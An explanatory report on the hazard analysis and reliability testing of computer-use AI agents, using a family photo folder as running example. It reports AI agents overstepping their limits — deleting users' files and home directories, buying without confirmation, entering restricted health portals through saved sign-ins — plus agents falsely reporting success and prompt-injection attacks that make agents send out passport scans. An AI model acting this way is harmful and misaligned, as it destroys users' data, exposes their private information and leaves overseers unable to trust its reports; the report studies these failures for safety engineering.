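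Zhong and colleagues also found that 40% of the losses with a known outcome were wholly or partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 31% were easy to reverse. The 40% applies to reported losses, not to all agent errors. Someone who fixes a mistake with one undo rarely files a report, which pushes the figure up. But most of the reports came from GitHub, where people tend to have version control. A typical family has nothing like it, so more of its losses would probably be permanent. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who lost a 700 GB home directory after an automatic change of model, rebuilt most of it from Git and session logs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

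The reports are much better at suggesting causes, and Wang and colleagues found a way to test those. For each incident, they built an offline copy of the situation with the blamed hazard in it, and a second copy that differed only in lacking the hazard. They then ran agents in both. If h is the harm and H the hazard, the quantity of interest is

τ = Pr(h | H present) − Pr(h | H absent).

Agents based on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% of runs without it. The evidence is strong for the set as a whole but weaker for individual incidents. Of 108 replications, 32 showed a statistically significant effect, and 23 more showed an effect in the same direction that was not significant. The paper's headline success rate of 89% also counts successes with older or weaker models and successes that came only after the team revised a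 failed replication.

The chance of harm in a real run depends on how often a hazard is present as well as how often the agent mishandles it, so 18% to 33% is not an overall failure rate for agents. Suppose an agent causes harm a quarter of the time when a folder contains a trap such as a junction. If one family folder in 100 contains a trap, one run in 400 causes harm. If one in 10,000 does, the rate falls to one run in 40,000. Nobody has surveyed family folders for traps, so both of these frequencies are guesses.

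Most of the harm seems accidental. Of the 72 incidents in the catalogue that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker, and the most common harm was data loss. Theft by prompt injection is probably undercounted, since its victims may never find out.

### Where a failure appears and where it began

Chen and colleagues divide an agent into three layers and its life into four stages to show who could have prevented a harm, since a list of causes alone doesn't. The perception layer works out what is on the computer, the decision layer chooses what to do, and the execution layer does it with the agent's authority. The stages are creation, when the developer trains the model; deployment, when someone connects it to tools and permissions; operation, when it runs; and maintenance, when updates change it or its surroundings. They assign each failure to the earliest stage where it was introduced or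 where someone could still have constrained it.

In Yue's case, the failure appeared during operation, in the execution layer, as a series of delete commands. The decision layer had failed slightly earlier, when compaction removed her instruction. A more careful model might not have helped, because its input no longer included the instruction. Zhong and colleagues found the same kind of loss in 28 of their reports.

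The failure was possible even earlier, because the agent had permission to delete files when suggesting what to delete required only permission to read them. Only a sentence in the conversation restrained it, and the harness could shorten that conversation. Either read-only access or a confirmation rule stored outside the conversation would have prevented the deletions. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, this is a deployment failure.

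The rule helps identify where to put a control, but it is a poor guide to blame. Someone could have prevented almost any deletion by withholding the power to delete, so the rule will attribute most cases to deployment. Users do part of the deployment on machines they control, and it would be harsh to fault Yue for connecting an email assistant to her email. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing each report to have more than one cause. They found that the harness contributed in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168 and the user in 105.

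### Failure modes for the Family folder

The request to "tidy up" is itself a likely cause of trouble. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) classifies small, harmless-looking wording changes by the unsafe behaviour they trigger in computer-use agents. In 100 cases, or 22.9% of its collection, emphasising a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result led to destructive deletion. The researchers were looking for failures, so the percentage doesn't predict how often a parent's request to tidy up would lead to deletion. The mechanism is easy to recognise, though, because an agent can always make a folder look tidier by deleting files.

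A failure modes and effects analysis of the task might start with these entries.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Would the parent notice? | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a folder of photographs | A script treats the folder as empty or temporary | Years of pictures disappear | Probably within days | From a backup, or from a cloud copy for a limited time |
| Deletes retouched pictures as duplicates | The agent compares names or appearance, not contents | The better version disappears | Perhaps not for years | As above, but the time limit has probably passed |
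| Overwrites one photograph with another | Two phones used the same file name | One picture disappears | Unlikely, since a file with that name still exists | Only from a backup or earlier version |
| Follows a link out of the folder | A shortcut or junction leads elsewhere | Files outside Family disappear | When something else stops working | Only if the backup covers that location |
| Deletes a cloud placeholder | The real contents are online, with a stub on the disk | The file disappears from every device | When a relative looks for it | For a limited time, through the cloud service |
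| Converts photographs to another format | The conversion drops the date and location | Nobody can sort the pictures by date | Rarely, since the pictures look the same | Only if the originals still exist |
| Misfiles a birth certificate | The agent misreads a scan | The parent can't find it when needed | On the day somebody needs it | Yes, with a log of old names and places |
| Sends passport scans to an outsider | Hidden text in a file, or a connector with too much access | Risk of identity fraud | Perhaps never | No |
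| Reports success after moving half the files | The agent doesn't check the result | The parent wipes the old phones | When a picture turns out to be missing | Probably not, because the other copies are gone |

Manufacturers often add a score for how frequently each failure occurs, but no useful frequency data exist for these agents. The closest figure comes from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark in which the worst-performing coding agent modified unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management cases, though modifying a file doesn't always damage it.

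The last two columns of the table affect each other. Davidov recovered his photographs, if the restore finished, because a missing folder is obvious and he called Apple within the 30 days. If the agent had deleted 200 retouched pictures from among thousands, the same iCloud feature would have been available, but his wife might not have noticed until the spring, when it was too late to use it. Damage that takes longer to notice therefore deserves a worse rating than its size suggests.

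### Trying to assign a grade

IEC 62304 classifies software by the injury it could cause, so losing the photographs puts the agent in Class A, the lowest class. That makes sense for medical devices but isn't much use here. If a folder contained a child's emergency allergy plan, the agent's class would depend on one file its developer doesn't know about. Other safety standards define harm more broadly. IEC 61508 includes damage to property and the environment, so there is precedent for counting losses other than injuries.

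Money is the easiest of these to measure, and it works well for purchases. The eggs cost $31.43, while an agent in Wang and colleagues' catalogue transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Money works badly for most of the Family folder, because the photographs have no market price. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November 2026, which would be worth little to anyone except the professor.

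Leaking the passport scans would be a privacy harm. The important distinction is between information the victim can quickly change, such as a password, and information they can't change at all, such as a date of birth.

Irreversibility seems closest to what the parent cares about. But permanently deleting a temporary file hurts nobody, so irreversibility has to modify some other measure of harm. It also depends on facts that the developer can't see. In a post on Google's forum titled *CRITICAL BUG*, one user reported that an agent had deleted a Windows drive, and that decades of family photographs and records were lost because there was no cloud copy.

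A harmful run usually affects only one household, but a vendor's customers all run much the same software, so the harm adds up across them. If a million households use an agent once a month and one run in 100,000 destroys a folder of photographs, about ten families lose their photographs every month. A regulator would care about all ten losses, whereas a parent has no reason to consider any but their own.

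The scale below illustrates one way to combine the first three measures. No standards body has adopted it. A failure takes the highest grade it reaches in any column.

| Grade | Files | Money | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user can restore them in minutes | The seller refunds it | It stays within the household |
| 2 | Restoring them takes hours or outside help | The household can absorb the loss | It gets out, but the user can change it |
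| 3 | Nobody can restore or recreate them | The household can't absorb the loss | It gets out, and the user can't change it |

The eggs are grade 1 or 2. Yue's emails are grade 1 if they were still in Gmail's trash, and Davidov's photographs turned out to be grade 2. But an engineer has to set the grade before the accident, without knowing whether Apple will have a copy of the files. If the engineer cautiously assumes it won't, an agent that can delete files in the Family folder is grade 3.

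Developers could lower that grade as medical manufacturers do, by counting protections outside the software. An agent that can't delete, overwrite or send anything, and that runs only after a program has checked the backup, might reasonably be grade 1. The agent must not be able to reach the backup, or the same mistake could remove both copies.

Controllability, which car makers rate alongside severity, also carries over well to agents. Yue was watching and still couldn't stop the agent from her phone. In the junction case, the cleanup removed roughly 500 files a second, so a user who took ten seconds to react would have lost about 5,000. For fast deletions, an agent would deserve the worst controllability rating even with an attentive user at the computer.

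### Grading the agent or grading its actions

A single grade for the whole agent, set by the worst thing it can do, is simple and hard to evade. But it puts nearly every agent with a shell in grade 3, even one used only to rename a spreadsheet. Developers would then have no incentive to build a more limited agent, because the limits would not change the grade.

Individual actions are hard to grade reliably, although grading them looks more precise. Listing file names might be grade 1, moving a file grade 2, and deleting or sending one grade 3, but the harness would have to decide the grade before the action runs, often from only the text of a command. In 52 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, filters that inspect commands failed because they couldn't see the effects. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever that file contains. Low-grade actions can also add up to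 a high-grade failure. An agent might copy the passport scans into a folder called Important on Monday and share that folder with the grandparents on Friday, and neither step looks alarming alone.

It is probably better to grade permissions. Permission to delete anything in Family is grade 3, whatever command uses it, while permission to move files is grade 1 if the moves are logged and overwrite nothing. The grade also lasts as long as the permission does. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

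This resembles how IEC 61508 grades each safety function separately. IEC 62304 also allows parts of a system to have different classes if the manufacturer can show that they are adequately separated. Under this approach, the function that refuses to overwrite a photograph would have an integrity level, but the language model would not.

### Does a general-purpose agent have an intended use?

A sceptic could object that hazard analysis is impossible for a general-purpose agent, because the analysis starts from an intended use and the agent does whatever its user asks. The maker of an infusion pump can list the ways in which delivering drugs might go wrong. But an agent that sorts photographs today might file a tax return tomorrow, so nobody can list all its hazards.

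Vendors weaken this objection when they advertise particular jobs, such as sorting a Downloads folder. US medical-device rules treat a maker's advertising as evidence of intended use, and it would be odd for a software company to advertise a job and then deny that it was an intended use. Safety engineers also analyse foreseeable misuse, so the analysis is worthwhile even if users don't follow the manual.

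The more complete reply is to declare an operating envelope and analyse only that. Whether this works depends on what happens when a user leaves the envelope. Yue's test inbox was effectively an envelope, and she left it by connecting a larger inbox. She had no reason to think that size mattered, and nothing in the software stopped her. In a forum thread called *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, another user reported that Codex deleted about 240 GB from his Downloads folder, which he had moved to a second drive to save space. Few people would consider a relocated Downloads folder an unusual operating condition.

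A sentence in the terms of service would have helped neither of them. The envelope must consist of conditions the harness can check, such as the number of files, the absence of links that lead outside, and the age of the last backup, and the harness must not run if any of them fails. It cannot check a description such as "household organisation" or "tidying".

This answers the objection only for the agent's behaviour inside the envelope. The sceptic is right that nobody has analysed its behaviour outside the envelope, and that includes most of what makes a general-purpose agent attractive.

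### When the screen controls something dangerous

Home computers also connect to workplaces. A nurse may open a hospital's record system on her personal laptop, and a plant engineer may connect to a controller from home. An agent that works through the screen can operate those programs too, so a mistake could injure someone.

Saved sign-ins make this more likely. In September 2026 the Australian government began investigating how an OpenAI agent had accessed government health portals. Wang and colleagues rebuilt one part of that incident, a portal with a restricted area and a browser that held a saved sign-in. Their agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of 30 control runs. The nurse's sign-in would give an agent the same authority it gives her.

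The existing classes don't settle how to treat such an agent. If a pump manufacturer ships the agent with its product, the agent becomes part of the medical device's software, and the injury test applies in full. If the nurse installs the agent herself, the manufacturer will have classified the pump's software without considering the agent, assuming that a trained person would read the screen and notice an absurd dose.

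If an engineer uses the agent to prepare or check a safety system, tool-qualification rules may apply. IEC 61508 sorts such tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as an agent that formats a manual, can't affect the safety software. T2 tools, such as an agent that runs the tests and summarises the results, might fail to reveal an error in it. T3 tools, such as an agent that types in the pressure limit for a shutdown valve, could put an error into it. The same agent could do all three tasks, so the class depends on the task, and approval for formatting wouldn't cover setting the limit. A plant could let the agent fill in the settings and have a second engineer compare every value with the approved list before anyone loads them into the controller.

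That arrangement works only before the plant is running. An agent that changes a setting on a live process is doing an operator's job, and rules for preparing software barely cover whether the agent is fit to do that job. A sensible envelope for a consumer agent excludes these programs altogether. The exclusion needs a technical block, such as a separate user account without the work sign-ins, because compaction could remove an instruction to leave the hospital's software alone.

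## How reliable are these agents when measured as safety engineers would?

A grade for the damage an agent could do doesn't measure how often it fails. A single demonstration doesn't help much either, because an agent that tidies a folder correctly half the time has an even chance of succeeding when a vendor films it. Ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. A score of 70% could come from an agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks, or from one that has a 70% chance on every task. The first agent is more useful because its owner can learn which jobs to give it.

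### Counting repeated runs

Two measures tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average the results over all the tasks.

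Suppose a tester runs an agent on five fresh copies of the Family folder and it succeeds four times. There are ten ways to choose three of those runs, and every choice contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1. Only four of the choices avoid the failed run, so pass^3 is 0.4. The parent needs pass^k because there is only one folder, while pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep whichever one works.

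Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied both measures to the original OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. Agent S3, a harness running GPT-5, completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, even though the instruction was the same.

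Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average success rate (pass^1) of 70.2% and succeeded in all three runs on 61.2% of tasks (pass^3). If every task had a 70.2% chance of success and the runs were independent, pass^3 would be only 34.6% (0.702³). The measured figure is much higher because tasks differ in difficulty, so the failures cluster in some of them. The other nine points of the average came from tasks that Claude completed in one or two of the three runs, which must make up between 13.5% and 27% of the total. It never completed the remaining 12% to 25%.

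How an average success rate affects households depends on whether failures cluster. If every family has the same 95% chance of a correct result each month, nearly half will see a failure within a year. If the agent instead always succeeds on 95% of folders and always fails on the other 5%, far fewer families would see a failure, but they would see one every month. Testers can more easily find and reproduce these repeated failures, provided the test set includes folders like the ones that cause them.

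### Why the same task can succeed and then fail

An engineer who works on flight software might try to fix this by removing randomness. Language models normally choose each word, or piece of a word, partly by chance. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three small open models always take the most likely choice, and stopped other requests on the same server from affecting the arithmetic. Pass^3 rose from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 0.222 to 0.166 for Qwen3-VL. All three models still did worse on pass^3 than on pass^1, presumably because the computer itself behaved slightly differently each time. Giving the models a fixed plan didn't consistently help either. The experiment didn't include the larger commercial models, which might respond differently.

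Three more capable models took part in the other experiments. The table gives their pass^3.

| Condition | GPT-5 with Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.454 | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the three runs | 0.416 | 0.557 | 0.355 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.576 | 0.673 | 0.382 |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.496 |
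| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.634 |

The cosmetic changes were to the wallpaper, icons, cursor size, dock position and time zone. With these changes, the number of tasks Claude completed every time fell by 20. GPT-5's number fell by ten, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi's hardly changed. The tests did not depend on the time zone, but work on a real folder might. For example, an agent that sorts photographs by date could put a picture taken late on New Year's Eve into the wrong year.

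Clarifying the instructions helped all three models, although Kimi's gain in pass^3 was small. One original task asked the agent to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could mean the font for the open document or for every future document. A request like "Tidy up this folder" is even vaguer. But the researchers based their clarifications on what the grading programs checked, and some of those programs were wrong. One task asked for five addresses, but its grader accepted exactly three, so the clarified instruction asked for three. Part of the measured gain came from changing instructions to match errors in the benchmark. A parent has no grading program to consult when clarifying a request, and may not know what they want until they see the result.

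Telling the agent what it had got wrong worked best. The feedback came from a simulated user, a language model that had access to the grading information. A real parent who notices that a retouched photograph is missing could give similar feedback, but having the agent tidy again would not restore the photograph.

The researchers also tried giving agents a plan based on their earlier successes and failures, as a product that stores past sessions might. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 0.576 to 0.651. Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.632 after the first round, then rose to 0.662 after the second. The researchers suspect that the advice Claude received was incomplete because Claude often worked through code, whose effects were hard for their reviewing program to detect. A parent who checks an agent's work by glancing at the file window could miss the same effects.

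### Four dimensions borrowed from safety engineering

Pass^k measures only whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) started instead from what aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control expect of a reliable system. They found four recurring dimensions and divided them into twelve metrics.

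| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs turn out alike? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which reflects both |
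| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how badly? | Compliance; harm severity |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA had 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk. Neither seems to require an agent to operate a screen. The agents called tools, ran code and queried databases, so although the results may reveal a good deal about the models, they may not measure errors such as misreading a screenshot or clicking in the wrong place.

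The benchmarks also needed repair. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the team used the other 26. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the corrected one. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the study's results, describes several loopholes in GAIA's harness. Agents could open a file containing the answers or find copies of the benchmark online. The team closed these loopholes before producing the final results.

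For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run succeeds, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if every run fails, because the researchers wanted a measure that didn't depend on accuracy.

The overall reliability score is easy to misread. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and is not the chance that a job will go well. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker completes only 16.7% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80 and an overall reliability of 0.69. The highest-ranked agent has an overall reliability of 0.87.

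The same feature complicates the study's main finding, that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy and only small gains in reliability, because a reliability score that starts near 0.7 has less room to rise than an accuracy score that starts near 17%. The separate dimensions are more informative, and progress on them is uneven.

Consistency has improved little. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but to take them in a different order. That could be harmless on a customer-service desk, but in the Family folder, an agent that deletes the original photographs before it has copied them and checked the copies may lose them. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can do a job in more ways.

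To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues inserted faults such as time-outs and server errors into a fifth of tool calls, and most models coped well. They also coped with changed date formats and renamed data fields. Surprisingly, rewording the instruction made more difference, and some models lost a good deal of accuracy when the researchers added the typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments found in ordinary users' messages.

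Predictability depends partly on calibration. A well-calibrated agent that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, and recent models have become better calibrated. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. According to Princeton's tracker, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 80% of the tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which results to check. The researchers asked for each agent's confidence after it had finished, whereas an agent that is about to delete something would have to express its doubts beforehand.

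### Putting a number on harm

The study's safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks that had one. GPT-5.5 has a compliance of 0.96 and a harm score of 0.45, so it broke a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.55. Multiplying these gives 0.022, and subtracting that from 1 gives a safety score of about 0.98. Recent models break fewer rules than older ones, and their most common violations on τ-bench were incorrect charges and refunds.

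Agents with the same high score, such as 0.98, can differ greatly in safety. The researchers give a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation, such as misnaming a folder, in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a severe violation, such as losing the family photographs, in 1% of tasks.

The team leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare, severe failures. It is still refining how it measures safety, according to its post *New Paper* on AI as Normal Technology. The reasoning is sound, but the safety score is also an average, so it can hide those failures too. Anyone assessing an agent for the Family folder should ask for a separate count of severe violations.

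The severity ratings are also debatable. GPT-4o, an older model, read the record of each run and rated every error from 0 to 10. Its instructions put the exposure of personal information between 6 and 8, which the researchers treated as medium severity and weighted at 0.5. Destructive operations were rated 8.5 or higher and received the full weight. Emailing the passport scans to a stranger would therefore count half as much as deleting a folder, even one with a backup, though a family would probably consider the email worse.

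Rabanser and colleagues argue that compliance tests could have revealed beforehand that OpenAI's Operator would buy things without confirmation, as it did with the eggs. This seems plausible only if a tester had thought to include a shop with a saved card.

### Accidental damage and deliberate attacks

Neither study measures how often an agent damages files while it operates a desktop. OSWorld's pass^k and the completion scores on OSWorld 2.0 don't separate harmless failures from harmful ones. IEC 61508 sets its targets for dangerous failures only, so we can't compare Claude's 30% failure rate with a safety integrity level until somebody sorts the failures by consequence.

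The closest available figures are failure rates of 18% to 33% in Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's internal test without Auto-review. Both tests were designed to provoke failures, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. The tests also used different tasks and definitions of failure, so the roughly tenfold gap between the figures doesn't measure how much safer Astra is than the agents in the first test.

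Prompt injection needs a separate test because attackers choose the text they inject. Neither of the two reliability studies reports how often injection succeeds, and Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial attacks.

An attacker needs only one success, so the risk implied by such a rate depends on the number of attempts. The relevant measure is pass@k, with the attacker's success in place of the agent's. If an injection works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure. Successes may also cluster, as OSWorld's failures do. A forged letter that reliably fools a particular model could work in every household that uses the model, yet the average success rate would be very low if a thousand worse forgeries all failed.

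A vendor's injection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also reports how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and which safeguards were on. Auto-review greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score in OpenAI's test, so a result with every safeguard running may reveal little about the same model in a hobbyist's harness. It also matters what the tester counts. An agent that tries to email the passport scans and is stopped by a filter has caused no harm, but it has obeyed the attacker. (Whether such filters can be relied on is a separate question.)

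### What these measurements leave out

Reliability engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't measure this probability, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent, what mix of tasks it will face, or what conditions a reliability claim should cover. They present their metrics as a way to start measuring while engineers work out these definitions.

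Those definitions are more manageable for a narrow operating envelope. A tester could define failure as the loss or alteration of any original file, collect a few hundred realistic family folders, and fix the harness version and permissions. Such a test would cover much less than GAIA, but it would come closer to measuring reliability as engineers define it.

Real users would complicate even that test. Both τ-bench and the OSWorld feedback experiment used language models to play the user, and simulated users don't walk away in the middle of a task. Rabanser and colleagues note that 90% success may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but not for an agent that acts alone. The same product could be either, depending on whether the user is watching.

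The tests also largely leave out long use. Rabanser and colleagues stopped each task after ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench. OSWorld's repeated runs start from the same state, whereas an agent that tidies a folder every month starts with whatever it did the month before. If it misfiles the birth certificates in January, it may treat the mistake as the family's filing system in February. A short test would probably also miss the loss of Summer Yue's instruction during compaction.

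The tests are also too small to reveal rare disasters. With five runs of each task, each model gets 825 runs on GAIA and 130 on τ-bench. An agent that destroyed a folder once in 10,000 runs would most likely finish them all without destroying one.

Newer models could do better than these. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The newest model on Princeton's tracker is Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, and the tracker doesn't include Claude Opus 4.8. These results also predate GPT-6 Astra.

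Better models will make separate reliability tests unnecessary only when they are close to perfect. If an agent completes 99% of runs, its pass^10 can't be lower than 0.90, however the failures are distributed. If it completes 70%, its pass^10 could be anywhere from zero to 0.70, so the average is a poor guide to repeatability.

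## How much testing would show that serious failures are rare?

Suppose a vendor wants to show that its agent almost never loses an original photograph. The vendor collects realistic family folders, runs the agent on each one, and compares the files before and after. After 3,000 runs, nothing is missing. The agent may still lose photographs too rarely for this test to detect, but a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after this result.

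### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a run loses a file. If p is the same for every run and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually look for the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

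p ≈ 3/n

If the agent completes 3,000 test runs without losing a file, the vendor can claim with 95% confidence that it loses a file in no more than one run in 1,000. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent meets the limit, because that also depends on what the vendor knew before the test.

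Showing that serious failures happen no more than once in a million runs requires 3 million runs without one. At five minutes each, those runs would take 250,000 hours, or more than 28 years on one computer. A thousand computers could finish in under eleven days, and a large company could afford that. It would also need 3 million suitable folders and a way to check every result.

The agent must also fail considerably less often than the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in a million runs on average has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million without a failure, while one that fails once in ten million has a 74% chance. If one run fails, the vendor needs about 4.7 million runs in total to make the same claim. If the vendor fixes the fault, it has to test the new version.

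### What one in a million means for a million users

If a million people each give the agent ten tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million tasks produces about ten failures every day. Each user would wait an average of 274 years for a failure. A year of trouble-free use by one person is only 3,650 tasks, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 1,200.

The vendor would need a failure rate of about one in 3.65 billion runs to expect no more than one lost folder a year among all those users. Demonstrating that rate would take 11 billion runs without a failure, or roughly 100,000 years of computing at five minutes per run.

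### Why tests can't reach aviation's targets

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

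Developers fix bugs as they test, so they could try to predict a program's future reliability from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

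They also considered having three teams write the program separately and using the majority result. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testers can't confirm independence at that level, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a less reliable program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. A vendor that uses one model to check another's deletions has a similar problem, since both might misclassify a retouched photograph as a duplicate.

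Testing takes less time when people use a system rarely and testers can run it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target requires only 16 days. Similarly, if an agent tidies a household's folder once a month, one computer could run fifty years' worth of that work in 50 hours, at five minutes a run, although checking the results might take longer than producing them.

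In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also examined evidence other than testing, including redundant designs and good engineering practice. They found that each kind has limits, and that even combined, they often fall several orders of magnitude short of what the most critical systems require. Other writers have since attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reply that they never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

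They also note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the simulation and the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each result is correct. If the oracle for the Family folder checked only whether every file name still existed, it would miss a photograph overwritten by another with the same name. The vendor could then run 3 million tests and record no failures, even if the agent had lost hundreds of pictures.

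### What earlier evidence can add

A vendor usually knows something about its software before the final test. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the unjustified details can determine the answer.

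*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets a certain goal. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

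Suppose the assessor starts with confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and n runs then succeed. The lowest confidence the assessor can have that the rate is below a less strict limit p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good agent only just meets the goal and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, so telling them apart takes the most testing.

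Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

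The table applies the same formula to an agent, with a goal a hundred times stricter than the claim.

| Claimed limit | Clean runs by the rule of three | With 90% prior confidence | With 10% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 750 | About 5,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 75,000 | About 520,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | About 750,000 | About 5.2 million |

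Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the testing to about a quarter, but showing a failure rate of one in a billion would still take an impractical amount. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a car could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The code that refuses to overwrite a file might provide similar support for an agent, but it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a language model alone.

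The method also requires much more testing once failures occur. In one of the car examples, with 43 fatalities, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that needs about 5 billion by the classical calculation. If the assessor has only confidence that the system meets a particular goal, no amount of failure-free testing can support a stricter claim.

A vendor can also collect evidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a small deployment and uses its clean record to estimate the chance of trouble-free operation over a limited future period. For an agent, the first stage might be a thousand households with verified backups. This limits the damage, but the evidence depends on those households noticing lost files.

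### Do agents fit the assumptions?

All these calculations assume that the tests represent real use, and the simplest ones also assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the vendor's 3,000 runs consisted of 30 runs on each of 100 folders. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given folder, repeating a run adds no information. The vendor then effectively has 100 tests and can claim only that the agent fails on no more than about 3% of folders. Real agents fall between this extreme and full independence, since their failures on OSWorld were only partly concentrated in particular tasks.

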